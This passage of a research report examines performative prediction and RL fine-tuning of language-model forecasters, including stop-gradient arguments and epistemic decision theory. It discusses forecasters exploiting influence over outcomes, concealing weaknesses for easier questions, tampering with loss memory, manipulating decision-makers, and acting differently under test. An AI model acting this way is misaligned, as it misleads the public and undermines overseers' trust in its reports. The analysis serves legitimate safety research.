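Some change would have occurred in any case, because the team built it into the simulation. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. Below about 60% accuracy, users and interests changed less with selection than with ordinary training. They changed more only above that level, which Krueger and colleagues took to mean that only fairly strong predictors could exploit their influence. But accuracy is partly a result of the change, because clicks are easier to predict on a site with one type of user, so the 60% figure doesn't measure skill alone. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on letting the user base change faster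 than individual interests.

These toy experiments from 2020 show that adding selection can change what a learner does even when its loss or reward stays the same, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

### Experiments in 2026

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether searches designed to find the performative optimum succeed, rather than whether selection exploits influence by accident. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves results about zeroth-order search but uses its credit-scoring experiments to study retraining.

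Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, tested a search that uses the trainer's knowledge of the loss formula, so the trainer needs trial deployments only to learn how outcomes respond. In the drift example, a trainer at 0.30 would also publish 0.40 for a while, which raises the event's probability to 0.325. Scoring the old report of 0.30 on the new outcomes gives an expected loss of 0.22 instead of 0.21. Dividing this 0.01 increase by the 0.10 change in the report gives 0.10, the influence term at 0.30.

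The trainer adds this estimate to the known loss on current data and predicts that a report of 0.25 will lower the loss by 0.0025. Publishing 0.25 lowers it by 0.00375, so the trainer accepts the step. If the loss had fallen by much less than predicted, the trainer would have kept the old report and tried a smaller step. The method converges to a near-stationary model, and this does not require a convex loss or a particular form of response.

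Du and colleagues compared the new method with five other approaches on a public credit-scoring dataset and on census records used to predict income. They used real records but simulated how people responded to the models. When everyone responded according to the same linear rule, PerfGD and the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues got closer to a stationary model than the new method did with the same amount of data. When the population contained two groups that responded in opposite directions, the new method came closest on both datasets, and the two-stage method could end further from a stationary model than it started.

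Some zeroth-order methods save data by using the ordinary gradient, which ignores influence, to suggest where to search. They made little progress with the two opposing groups because the influence term made up almost all of the full gradient. The ordinary gradient's direction was at least 77 degrees from the correct one.

Du and colleagues point out that a trial can affect the people exposed to it even if the trainer rejects the step. In the drift example, publishing 0.40 to measure the response makes the event more likely throughout the trial.

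## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of forecasters

The searches in the previous section need someone to choose which predictions to report. A language model's predictions vary without that choice, because it samples its answers and so gives somewhat different probabilities when asked the same question several times. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-rewarded probabilities more likely. If people react to each probability before the trainer scores it, the reward includes the effect of their reaction.

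### A forecaster that samples its reports

Suppose a forecaster draws each report p from a distribution π, publishes it, observes the outcome y, and receives the negative Brier loss, R = −(p − y)², as its reward. Its expected reward is the average of −L(p, f(p)) over reports drawn from π.

Training changes how often each report comes up. It does not change the expected loss of any particular report: publishing 0.25 in the drift example costs 0.20625 on average, however often the forecaster does it. So only π needs differentiating, and the slope of the expected reward is

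average of R × (slope of log π(p)).

This is the policy gradient, which the trainer can compute from the sampled report, the reward that followed, and the model's own probabilities. The estimators in the section on performative gradients also needed the slope of f, but this one doesn't use f at all, because the public's reaction has already affected R.

For reports drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the slope of log π(p) with respect to m is (p − m)/s². Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from R to reduce noise. Each update then moves the mean towards a report if its reward was above the baseline and away from it if the reward was below.

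In the drift example, the expected loss from reporting p is 0.5p² − 0.2p + 0.225. If the sampled reports have mean m and standard deviation s, the average loss is 0.5(m² + s²) − 0.2m + 0.225, ignoring the rare draws outside 0 to 1. The slope in m is m − 0.2, so the mean report settles at 0.20 regardless of the spread. If training can also adjust the spread, the spread shrinks, because it only adds to the loss.

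With a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a good baseline, the forecaster would need to publish roughly 6,000 forecasts, each with its own outcome, before the expected downward push reached twice its standard error.

### Learning the value of each report

Other reinforcement-learning methods estimate a *value function*, V(p), which is the expected reward for each report, and then favour the reports with the highest estimates. If the trainer fits V by least squares to published reports and the rewards they received, V(p) approaches the average reward at p, which is −(0.5p² − 0.2p + 0.225). This average peaks at p = 0.20, which is also the policy gradient's target. The slope of V is 0.2 − p, the full performative gradient with its sign reversed, even though the trainer never estimates f separately.

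This works only if the forecaster tries a range of reports and the trainer scores each on its own outcomes. If every report were instead scored on outcomes from days when 0.30 was published, V(p) would be −(p − 0.30)² − 0.21, which peaks at 0.30. Many algorithms also learn a value function that takes only the question as input. This function serves as the baseline and can't rank reports.

### Training on settled prediction-market questions

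Developers of language-model forecasters mostly train on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones is slow. For example, if a model's training data end in April, the trainer can ask it in June to predict events in May and score its answers immediately. The model's predictions cannot affect these past outcomes, so the policy gradient contains only the accuracy term.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date and used the negative Brier loss as the reward. A second set of experiments added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, which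 resembles live training, but every outcome had already been decided, so the model's predictions could not affect it.

Turtel and colleagues compared several algorithms, the best known of which is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and ReMax, which in their version subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's mean.

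Averaging seven forecasts from the model trained with ReMax on the larger set gave a Brier loss of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Turtel and colleagues then simulated a one-share bet on every question, and the model made $52 on a total stake of $433. They ran the simulation after training and used recorded prices, so the model was never rewarded for profit and its bets could not affect the market.

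Without extra safeguards, the standard GRPO model was badly overconfident: 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, against 7.9% when rewards were not divided by their standard deviation. The division can cause this overconfidence. Suppose the sampled reports are all close to m. If the event happens, the reward rises with the report at a rate of about 2(1 − m), and if it does not, the reward falls at a rate of about 2m. Without the division, these upward and downward pushes balance on average when m equals the true probability. The division makes them equally strong, so the report for an event with a 30% chance gets seven downward pushes for every three upward ones and falls towards zero.

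None of this involves influence, but anyone running a closed-loop experiment could easily mistake it for influence, because both push the report below 0.30 in the drift example.

Later work has mostly dropped the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with known answers, using a Brier reward and groups of eight answers. On a forecasting tournament's scale, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Mantic's research agents had gathered the evidence before training began, so the model's predictions could not affect the outcomes or the evidence.

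### Questions made from past news

Prediction markets have a limited number of questions, so other teams generate them from news archives. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, started with about 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model used the articles to write questions, mostly ones with a name or a place as the answer. Another discarded unsuitable questions and removed clues to the answer. About 52,000 questions remained. When the team didn't remove the clues, training made the model worse at forecasting.

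The model, which has 8 billion parameters, gives a short answer and its confidence that the answer is right. It is trained with GRPO, again without the division, and its reward is a Brier-type score plus a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. With the Brier-type score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The bonus reduced that to about 4%. It does not encourage false confidence, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier-type score than gpt-oss-120b, which is many times its size.

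If the model's stated confidence c equals the probability that its answer is correct, this reward averages c + c², so a model that could influence outcomes would earn more by making its answers more likely to come true. On archived news, it can earn more only by picking better answers, because the outcomes are already fixed.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) applied a similar approach to Qwen3-32B. Rewarding the model with proper scores on real outcomes reduced its Brier loss by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model outperformed a Qwen3 model seven times larger.

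*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that yes-or-no questions written from news articles favour events that happened. It gives examples so specific that a sensible forecaster would normally answer no, although the correct answer is yes. A model trained on such questions could learn to overestimate the probability of unlikely events without having influenced any of them.

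### Agents that do their own research

The newest systems let the model search for evidence during training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 past Polymarket events. The model forecast most events on several dates before they were settled, and could search only articles available by each date. The reward was the negative Brier loss, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers, and the algorithm was GRPO without the division. On later events, the model's Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These questions can have many possible answers, and the team added up the squared errors over all of them, so the losses aren't comparable with those above.)

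To see where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the old and new models the same articles. The new model's loss was about 0.06 lower, so most of the gain came from using evidence better. Articles the new model found lowered every tested model's loss, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a Brier reward to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, ahead of four commercial models including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The questions were hard because the team had kept only those on which traders were still undecided. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

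*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (November 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on records of forecasting runs. It uses a different kind of reward, based on a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. If the criteria cover only the quality of the research and reasoning, the model earns nothing by influencing the outcome, even when the question is still open.

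### Training on live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a closed loop. Every evening the system collects roughly 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given range. The model searches the web and writes four forecasts for each question. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes the following evening, and updates the model by GRPO with the negative Brier loss as the reward. Three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

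These outcomes were still undecided when the model made its forecasts. But the procedure does not publish the forecasts, so hardly anyone could have reacted to them, and publishing them would not have affected some of the events, like the weather, anyway. There was also little data. On average, the system discarded about 36% of questions because it could not find their outcomes in time. At that rate, eight days would yield about 2,600 scored questions, less than half of the 6,000 separate outcomes needed in the drift example.

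*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also generates questions about the coming day, but it separates research from prediction. One group of agents gathers evidence while a question is open. After the event, another group learns to forecast from the saved evidence, using GRPO among other methods. In the formal description, the reward is 1 if the outcome the model rated most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 points for each of two models, and the complete system ranked first on FutureX, a weekly forecasting benchmark, for three weeks in a row. The predicting agents cannot affect the evidence or outcomes they train on, because the evidence is stored and the outcomes are already settled.

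Their forecasts can still affect later training data. Another part of the system analyzes the forecaster's failures and writes more questions of the kinds it gets wrong, such as exact numerical forecasts. A forecaster that concealed a weakness might get easier questions later. Chen and colleagues note that some weaknesses, such as overconfidence, escape this diagnosis. But the incentive to conceal weaknesses is, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, present but hidden, because the reward Chen and colleagues describe scores each forecast only on its own question, so the update gives no credit for easier questions later.

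Models can also be trained on open questions without waiting for the outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) treated the current Polymarket prices of 512 heavily traded questions as the correct probabilities and rewarded models for matching them. These target prices were already fixed. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

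### Several reports, one outcome

If Han and colleagues published their forecasts, all four forecasts for a question would share one outcome, because the event happens only once. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose a model samples G reports for one event and the public sees their average, p̄. The true probability is then q = f(p̄) for the whole group. Given the reports, the expected reward of report pᵢ is

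−(pᵢ − q)² − q(1 − q).

The unpredictability part, q(1 − q), is the same for every report in the group. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it and leaves

(average squared error in the group) − (pᵢ − q)².

A report does well only if it is closer to the shared probability than the other reports in the group. Making the event more predictable raises every reward in the group equally, so no report gains an advantage.

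In the drift example, the change in the model's mean report depends on whether the sampled reports share an outcome. Suppose the mean is 0.20 and the model samples 0.15 and 0.25. If each report had its own outcome, both would have an expected loss of 0.20625, so the mean would stay at 0.20. If they share an outcome, the public sees 0.20 and the true probability is 0.275. The report of 0.25 is much closer to that probability, so the mean rises. When the mean is 0.30 and the reports are 0.25 and 0.35, the true probability is also 0.30. Both reports are equally far from it, so the mean stays at 0.30.

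One complication is that q still depends on the sampled reports. A group whose average happens to be high raises q, which favours its higher members, and a group with a low average does the opposite. If the sampling is symmetric and f is a straight line, these effects cancel exactly. For normally distributed reports, the expected update to the mean is

2(1 − 1/G) × (f(m) − m),

which is zero only at a fixed point. For a smooth, curved f, the result holds approximately when the sampling noise is small. Publishing one report from the group at random gives the same expected update in the drift example.

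The choice of baseline matters here. A learned baseline that does not depend on the outcome, unlike the group's mean reward, leaves q(1 − q) in place. Each report then gets credit for its own share of the published average, and the update contains the accuracy term plus 1/G of the influence term. The mean settles at a compromise:

| Arrangement in the drift example | Mean report settles at |
|---|---|
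| Each report has its own outcome, either baseline | 0.20 |
| Four reports share an outcome, learned baseline | 0.28 |
| Eight reports share an outcome, learned baseline | 0.29 |
| Two or more reports share an outcome, group mean subtracted | 0.30 |

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's mean scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. Their proof assumes that the sampled reports do not affect the outcome, which is true for archived events. If the reports affect a shared outcome, subtracting the mean also changes the update's direction, as the last rows of the table show.

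*Joint Scoring Rules* deliberately cancels the same part of the loss by making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. In GRPO the cancellation is a side effect of a noise-reduction technique, and an engineer could remove it without noticing by switching to a learned baseline and sampling one report per question. The cancellation also doesn't steer training away from harmful fixed points. The expected update has the same form as in repeated gradient descent, so a forecaster that started at 61% for the bank would still drift towards 90%.

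### What would close the loop

Publishing forecasts on live questions would let them affect outcomes, but whether training then rewards that influence depends on how many forecasts share an outcome. The incentive would be strongest for forecasts about individuals. Suppose a clinic's model tells patients how likely they are to miss an appointment, and patients with identical records receive different sampled forecasts. Each forecast then has its own outcome, so subtracting the group's mean reward no longer cancels the influence. If patients respond as in the drift example, training again leads to 0.20.

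A model that forecasts the same event on several dates could also benefit from its own influence, because an early published forecast might make the event more certain and so improve the scores of all the later ones. Ye and colleagues reward each date separately, so the early forecast gets no credit for this improvement. They suggest sharing credit across dates in future work, so that a model can learn to keep notes that help its later forecasts. If the model were trained on live, published forecasts, that change would also reward early forecasts for making the event easier to predict.

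A reward based on trading profit would create a different incentive. Suppose the forecaster has paid 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the drift event happens, and then publishes a report p. Its expected profit is f(p) − 0.30, or 0.25p − 0.075 dollars. An honest report of 0.30 earns nothing on average, while a report of 1 earns 17.5 cents. If the forecaster had instead paid 70 cents for a share in the event not happening, its best report would be 0. Unlike the Brier loss, trading profit includes no penalty for inaccurate reports, so nothing limits the exaggeration. Levy's target could also reward influence over the market if the trainer recorded the price after publishing the forecast. Traders who trusted the forecast would move the price towards it, and the model would get a better reward without having become more accurate.

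When a forecaster is rewarded for user reactions, such as ratings or continued use of an app, its reward depends on how its forecasts affect users, even if they can't affect the event being forecast. Each user reacts to the forecast they saw, so each forecast receives its own reward. Training then favours forecasts that users like, which may be more reassuring or more dramatic than the evidence supports.

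### Evidence on language-model forecasters

A search of research preprints found no experiment that trained a language-model forecaster on outcomes its own forecasts could have changed. The search did not cover news reports or company announcements, or look specifically for models rewarded with trading profit or user reactions, so such systems may exist. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey, notes that nobody has tested whether the skill of one model trained on news questions carries over to trading with real money. The systems described above show that reinforcement learning can improve forecasts of events that the model does not affect, but they provide no direct evidence about whether a language model would learn to exploit its influence.

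A simulation could test this without publishing forecasts about real events. *TimeSeek* (2026) suggests building artificial prediction markets for training, in which researchers could measure an agent's effect on the market. A simpler test could build on Levy's experiment with arithmetic problems whose answers fall between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no with that chance, and trained a small model on the outcomes. The results depended on the random draws. In one run they were closer to those of a model trained on the exact answers, and in another to those of a model rewarded only for its formatting.

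A researcher could make outcomes depend on the model's answers by letting each sampled answer p move the event's chance a quarter of the way from the correct value c to p, and drawing a separate outcome for each answer. An honest model would answer c. A model that fully exploited its influence would answer 1.5c − 0.25, which is 20% when the correct answer is 30%, and 80% when it is 70%. Drawing one shared outcome for all the answers to a problem would test whether subtracting the group's mean reward removes the incentive to exploit this influence. The researcher would also need a control run in which the chance stays at c, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a model's answers too extreme even when they don't affect the outcome.

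## What the stop-gradient argument guarantees

Supervised training on sampled outcomes leaves the influence term out of every update. It is tempting to conclude that a predictor trained this way will never use its forecasts to make events easier to predict. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The update contains no influence term.
2. Training therefore puts no pressure on the model to exploit influence.
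3. The trained model therefore does not exploit influence.

Anyone with the training code can check the first step. The second step fails if anything besides the update selects among models. The third is a prediction about how a model will behave in situations that may differ from its training, and needs separate evidence.

### What the update leaves out

The first step is true for a report's effect on its own event, because the training program treats the outcome as a fixed number. It also extends, less securely, to influence on other questions, a case the AI safety researcher Abram Demski examined in an informal essay, *Partial Agency* (2019). Suppose a network can answer one question in a way that makes a later question easier, adding 0.05 to its loss on the first question and cutting its loss on the later one by 0.20. The network's total loss would fall. But the update on the first question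 weakens whatever produced the manipulative answer, while the update on the later question strengthens whatever produced the good answer there, and these may be different parts of the network. Parts that merely take advantage of the easier question get credit without being penalized for the manipulation, and Demski compares them to parasites. If ten parts shared the credit equally, the manipulating part would get a credit of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.05, so training would gradually remove it.

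Demski also points out an exception, which arises if the part that manipulates the first question happens to be the part that answers the later one. That part then receives the whole 0.20, and training strengthens it. Demski thinks this arrangement would be fragile, but offers the argument only as a rough intuition and leaves open whether anyone can formalise it. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents give reason for caution, since some kept cooperating although the algorithm gave no weight to the future. An update without an influence term can still reward influence by accident, though it doesn't do so systematically.

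### Selection outside the update

Suppose a company trains two forecasters on the same archive, starting from different random parameters, and they do equally well on recorded outcomes. For banks whose depositors will read the forecast, one reports 10% and the other 100%. Under the bank's response function, their expected losses in live use are 0.09 and 0.054, respectively. If the company keeps the one with the lower live loss, it keeps the one that causes bank runs, even though both were trained only with ordinary supervised updates.

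This choice needs much less data than the drift example did because the forecasts strongly influence the outcomes. With separate, similar banks, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 340 forecasts from each model, compared with 17,000 for reports of 0.20 and 0.30.

Selection also requires at least one training run to produce a forecaster that exploits its chance to influence events, but such runs can be rare. If one run in a hundred produced an exploiting forecaster, a company that compared 50 runs would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and choosing by live score would tend to favor it.

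Rubi Hudson, one of the two researchers who had analysed stop-gradients in 2023, returned to the question a year later. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, listed four routes by which a predictor could come to exploit influence even if no one deliberately trained it on that gradient:

- The model searches among possible predictions and picks one by its expected score.
- Selection other than gradient descent acts on models, for example population-based training or economic competition.
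- A model trained only on historical data generalises to exploiting influence when it meets a situation where it knows its prediction matters.
- Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

Economic competition can defeat the second step even if no developer selects models by live accuracy, because customers do so when they move to the forecaster with the best published record. Search and generalisation can defeat the third step even when nobody compares models on live outcomes.

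### Rules that agree on every record

A model trained on records learns some rule for producing reports. Several rules give identical reports when the report cannot affect the outcome, but different reports when it can.

Take the navigation service again, where the probability of a jam is 0.9 − 2p for forecasts up to 0.45 and zero above that. Suppose the road jams on 70% of days when the service publishes nothing. The table compares this road with a recorded event and with an event that has three possible true reports, at 10%, 30% and 50%, and a 30% chance if nobody publishes anything. (Its response function has the same form as the bank's.)

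| Rule the model has learned | Recorded event with a 30% chance | Road | Event with three true reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the chance the event has if nobody sees the forecast | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Report any number that will come true | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10, 0.30 or 0.50 |
| Among numbers that will come true, report the one with the lowest expected loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Report the number with the lowest expected loss, counting its effect | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0 |

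A developer who tests the model on held-out records sees only the first column of reports, where all four rules score the same. The four rules also have the same training loss and gradient on those records.

In the road example, the model that doesn't account for its own effect does worst. It forecasts a 70% chance of a jam, everyone stays away, and the road is always clear, so its loss is 0.49. The true forecast of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21. The exploiting forecast of 38% lowers the chance of a jam to 14% and the expected loss to 0.178. The three-step argument therefore doesn't rule out a model that avoids exploiting its influence but is still badly wrong.

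Treutlein and Hudson wrote that a model trained on historical data may learn to match its predictions to its beliefs and never learn to optimise outcomes, because optimising them would have brought no advantage in training. They also warned that a model could pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training gave it the right incentives on every example.

There is a reasonable argument that exploitation is the less likely generalisation. It requires the model to work out what each possible report would cause and compare the results, and this extra computation would not improve its score on recorded data. But a capable forecaster may learn most of what exploitation requires anyway. Many past events were influenced by polls, credit ratings and weather warnings, so a model that predicts them well has to learn how people react to forecasts. It would still have to apply that knowledge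 to its own report, and training on records neither rewards nor penalises this.

High accuracy on past questions cannot show which of the four rules in the table a predictor follows. For example, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a language model write several lines of reasoning, each ending in a forecast, for settled Polymarket questions. It ranked pairs of these against the actual outcomes and trained the model to prefer the better of each pair. The model's forecasts improved, but all four rules would have earned the same rankings because none of the forecasts could change an outcome.

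### Models that search for a good score

A network might learn to forecast by considering several reports, estimating the expected loss of each, and giving the one with the lowest. AI safety researchers call a trained model that runs such a search an *inner optimiser*. On recorded events, the search returns the true probability because the score is strictly proper.

In the drift example, the published report depends on how the model searches. If it estimates the event's probability once, as 0.30, and uses that estimate to compare all reports, it will publish 0.30. If it re-estimates the probability for each candidate report, it will publish 0.20, which has the lowest expected loss, 0.205. None of its parameters has to change between the archive and the live event. The stop-gradient removes a derivative from the training update, but it doesn't restrict a search that the model runs itself.

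Demski warned against reading *Partial Agency* as a direct argument against inner optimisers. The argument about parasites relies on parts of a network competing for credit. If a single structure produces all the answers by intelligent search, it receives all the credit, and few rivals can copy its benefits. It could also give ordinary, shortsighted answers throughout training while having longer-range aims.

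In comments on the essay, Wei Dai went further, suggesting that a model might come to aim for a low number in the memory location where the computer stores its loss. That aim would lead to good answers on very diverse questions until the model became capable enough to tamper with the memory instead. Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because animals evolved simple aims such as avoiding pain, not the aim of spreading their DNA, which takes a complicated model of the world even to state. An aim about a particular memory location looks similarly complicated. Dai replied that simpler aims would score less well on diverse data, so enough further training might still favour the complicated one. A third commenter described how a system that aims for accurate answers could notice, after training, that they always coincide with certain contents of memory, and gradually come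 to aim for those contents.

No one in that exchange had experimental evidence. The objection from complexity is also weaker against publishing 0.20, which is a much less unusual failure than tampering with memory. To publish 0.20, a model that already searches by expected loss only needs to let its estimate of the outcome vary with the report it is evaluating, which requires no concept of its own hardware.

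The predictor does have to recognise that the published forecast is the report it is choosing. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, raised the possibility that a predictor's picture of the world might include a system that makes accurate predictions without the predictor treating that system as itself. Such a predictor would predict the published number as it predicts anything else, and would not see it as a choice. The name Predict-O-Matic comes from Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about an imagined prediction AI.

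A predictor that searches by expected score could also do harm inside a larger system. *Predictors as Agents* considers a second network that chooses actions based on the predictor's forecasts. The predictor could steer the whole system towards situations that are easy to predict, even if they are worse by the standard the second network is supposed to meet. Supervised updates on sampled outcomes do not systematically reward such steering, so the risk again depends on what the predictor has learned to do internally.

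### Finding a report that comes true

In the road example, a forecaster kept ignorant of its own influence for safety would forecast 0.70, the worst forecast in the table. A forecaster that publishes only once, with no later retraining to correct it, must solve p = 0.9 − 2p to be right, so it can't be honest without reasoning about its own effect.

Treutlein and Hudson describe this reasoning as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses the report p that scores best against the current belief q, and the other sets q to f(p), the event's true probability after that report. If the two take turns in the drift example, the report approaches 0.30, as it does in repeated refitting. The fixed points are the game's Nash equilibria, where neither part can do better by changing only its own choice.

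Now suppose the first part takes into account that the belief will adjust to whatever report it chooses. It then picks the report with the lowest expected loss after the adjustment, which is 0.20. The two parts and their information about f are the same as before, and only the order of moves has changed. That order makes no difference on recorded events.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer predictors that reason in the first way because these predictors report their true beliefs and do not optimise which fixed point results. Honest reports give people better information for their decisions and let designers try to make a safe fixed point the only one. Treutlein and Hudson also regard a fixed point reached by accident as safer than one chosen in pursuit of a goal that people do not share.

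Both reasons are strong when the alternative is a forecaster that counts its influence, which would falsely report 0 for the event with three true reports. But both have limits. A true report can be uninformative. Perdomo gives examples in which predictions exactly match the probabilities they bring about but explain none of the variation in outcomes. The third rule in the table, which picks the most predictable of the true reports, satisfies the first reason but violates the second, so a model whose reports are always true could still be selecting among outcomes.

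Treutlein and Hudson warn that a stop-gradient predictor may optimise outcomes while finding a fixed point. The danger is easiest to see when no number is a fixed point, as with the event that happens only after a forecast below one half. But a language model can publish an explanation with its number, and some explanation might be so confusing or frightening that people stop reacting in the usual way and the number becomes correct. A model that searched hard enough for a true report would find that explanation. It would have changed how people behave in order to be accurate, even with no preference for low loss beyond a preference for being right. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think the safest predictors are those that predict only things they cannot influence.

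Something similar can happen without any search. In the discussion after Demski's parable, one participant imagined a person who often asks the system what they are going to do and tends to follow the answer. The system's early predictions make the person slightly more predictable. The system learns the patterns in the person's behaviour, especially those that work well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point, though neither the learning algorithm nor the person is looking for one. If the system learns to anticipate this process, it will predict the end result directly, and part of the search will then take place inside the model.

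### Records that other forecasters have shaped

Training data are rarely free of influence from earlier forecasters, who may have changed the outcomes the data record. How this affects a new model depends on what its developers train it to match.

Training a predictor on outcomes usually results in a mistaken forecast. Suppose that in the drift example, earlier forecasters published 0.90 for half of the events, which then happened 45% of the time, and 0.10 for the rest, which happened 25% of the time. A new model that does not see the old forecasts learns the average, 0.35, and publishing 0.35 brings the true probability to about 0.31. The forecast is off by almost four percentage points, but the model has not exploited its effect on the events, and retraining would correct the error.

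Such records can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Rodemann and colleagues study the worst case, in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions made about them while the wider population does the opposite. For example, an app's forecasts could fit its existing users almost perfectly, but only because those users saw the forecasts.

Training on other forecasters' reports threatens the argument more directly. Suppose an archive contains the published numbers of a forecaster that had learned to exploit its influence and always printed 0.20. A new model trained to reproduce those numbers will also print 0.20, even though the update has no influence term, nobody selects among models by live accuracy, and the model generalises as intended. The new model does not exploit its influence on purpose, but its reports have the same effect on the public as if it did. Developers train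 large language models on text that includes published forecasts, so these models learn to imitate forecasters as well as to predict events.

A model might also pick up the disposition from descriptions of it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment site, reports the effect named in its title. Reward hacking means getting a high score by gaming the measure of success, and choosing a forecast to make the outcome predictable is arguably an example. The finding is not about forecasters, but it weakens the assumption that a model acquires only habits that training rewarded.

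### Removing the influence term from a model that already exploits it

Hudson tested how much a stop-gradient helps once exploitation has begun, using a small artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A model predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision-maker chose among the actions, favouring those with the best predictions. The model was scored only on its prediction for the chosen action. Hudson first trained models on the full gradient, including the part that ran through the decision-maker's choice. They learned to steer the choice towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy on the chosen actions was high, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

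Hudson then removed the part of the gradient that ran through the choice, which makes the training resemble prediction of historical data. The models became less manipulative and the decision-maker did better. But another objective, which set two different predictions from the same model against each other, reduced the manipulation faster and further. Hudson guesses that this objective led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

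If that is right, it points to a general weakness. When a forecaster outputs 0.20 in the drift example, the event happens on 27.5% of days, and ordinary updates correct the forecast. But when a model's false description of an action persuades people not to take it, the model rarely gets data on what the action would have led to, so the same kind of update does little to correct the description.

In a robustness check, Hudson trained models on historical data first and found no major change in the results. Initial training on records therefore seems to give little protection if later training rewards influence. The experiment does not test the route that matters most for the third step, in which a large predictor trained only on records comes to pursue accuracy as a goal. Hudson's models exploited influence because gradient updates trained them to, and they were far too small to show whether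 such a predictor would develop that goal.

A researcher could test that by including the response function in the question. In the drift example, an answer of 0.20 would suggest exploitation. The road example would be a better test because the answers 0.38, 0.30 and 0.70 would also distinguish honesty from obliviousness. The researcher would first need to check that the model can calculate the chance of a jam after any given forecast, because otherwise its answer wouldn't be evidence about its aims. Even if it can, it might recognise the question as a test and behave differently in use.

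### Rational belief and trained behaviour

Philosophers have faced the same choice between 0.20 and 0.30 in a debate about what it is rational to believe. *Epistemic decision theory* applies the tools of decision theory to belief, with accuracy as the thing of value. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves challenged it with cases in which a belief affects its own truth:

- Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is a fixed point, but the expected Brier loss is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.
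- Alice's boss prefers diffident employees, so her chance of promotion is one minus her confidence that she will get it. Only 50% comes true, and it also has the lowest expected loss.
- Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a probability of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten is a coin toss, and her expected squared errors add up to 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will certainly come, and her total error is only 1.

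Greaves argued that a theory based only on accuracy would require Emily to deny what she sees. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that this confuses the act of adopting a belief with the belief itself. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Similarly, actions are good when they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good when they fit the world. Emily's act of adopting the false belief would produce the most accuracy, but the belief itself fits the world badly, and Konek and Levinstein hold that rational belief depends on fit.

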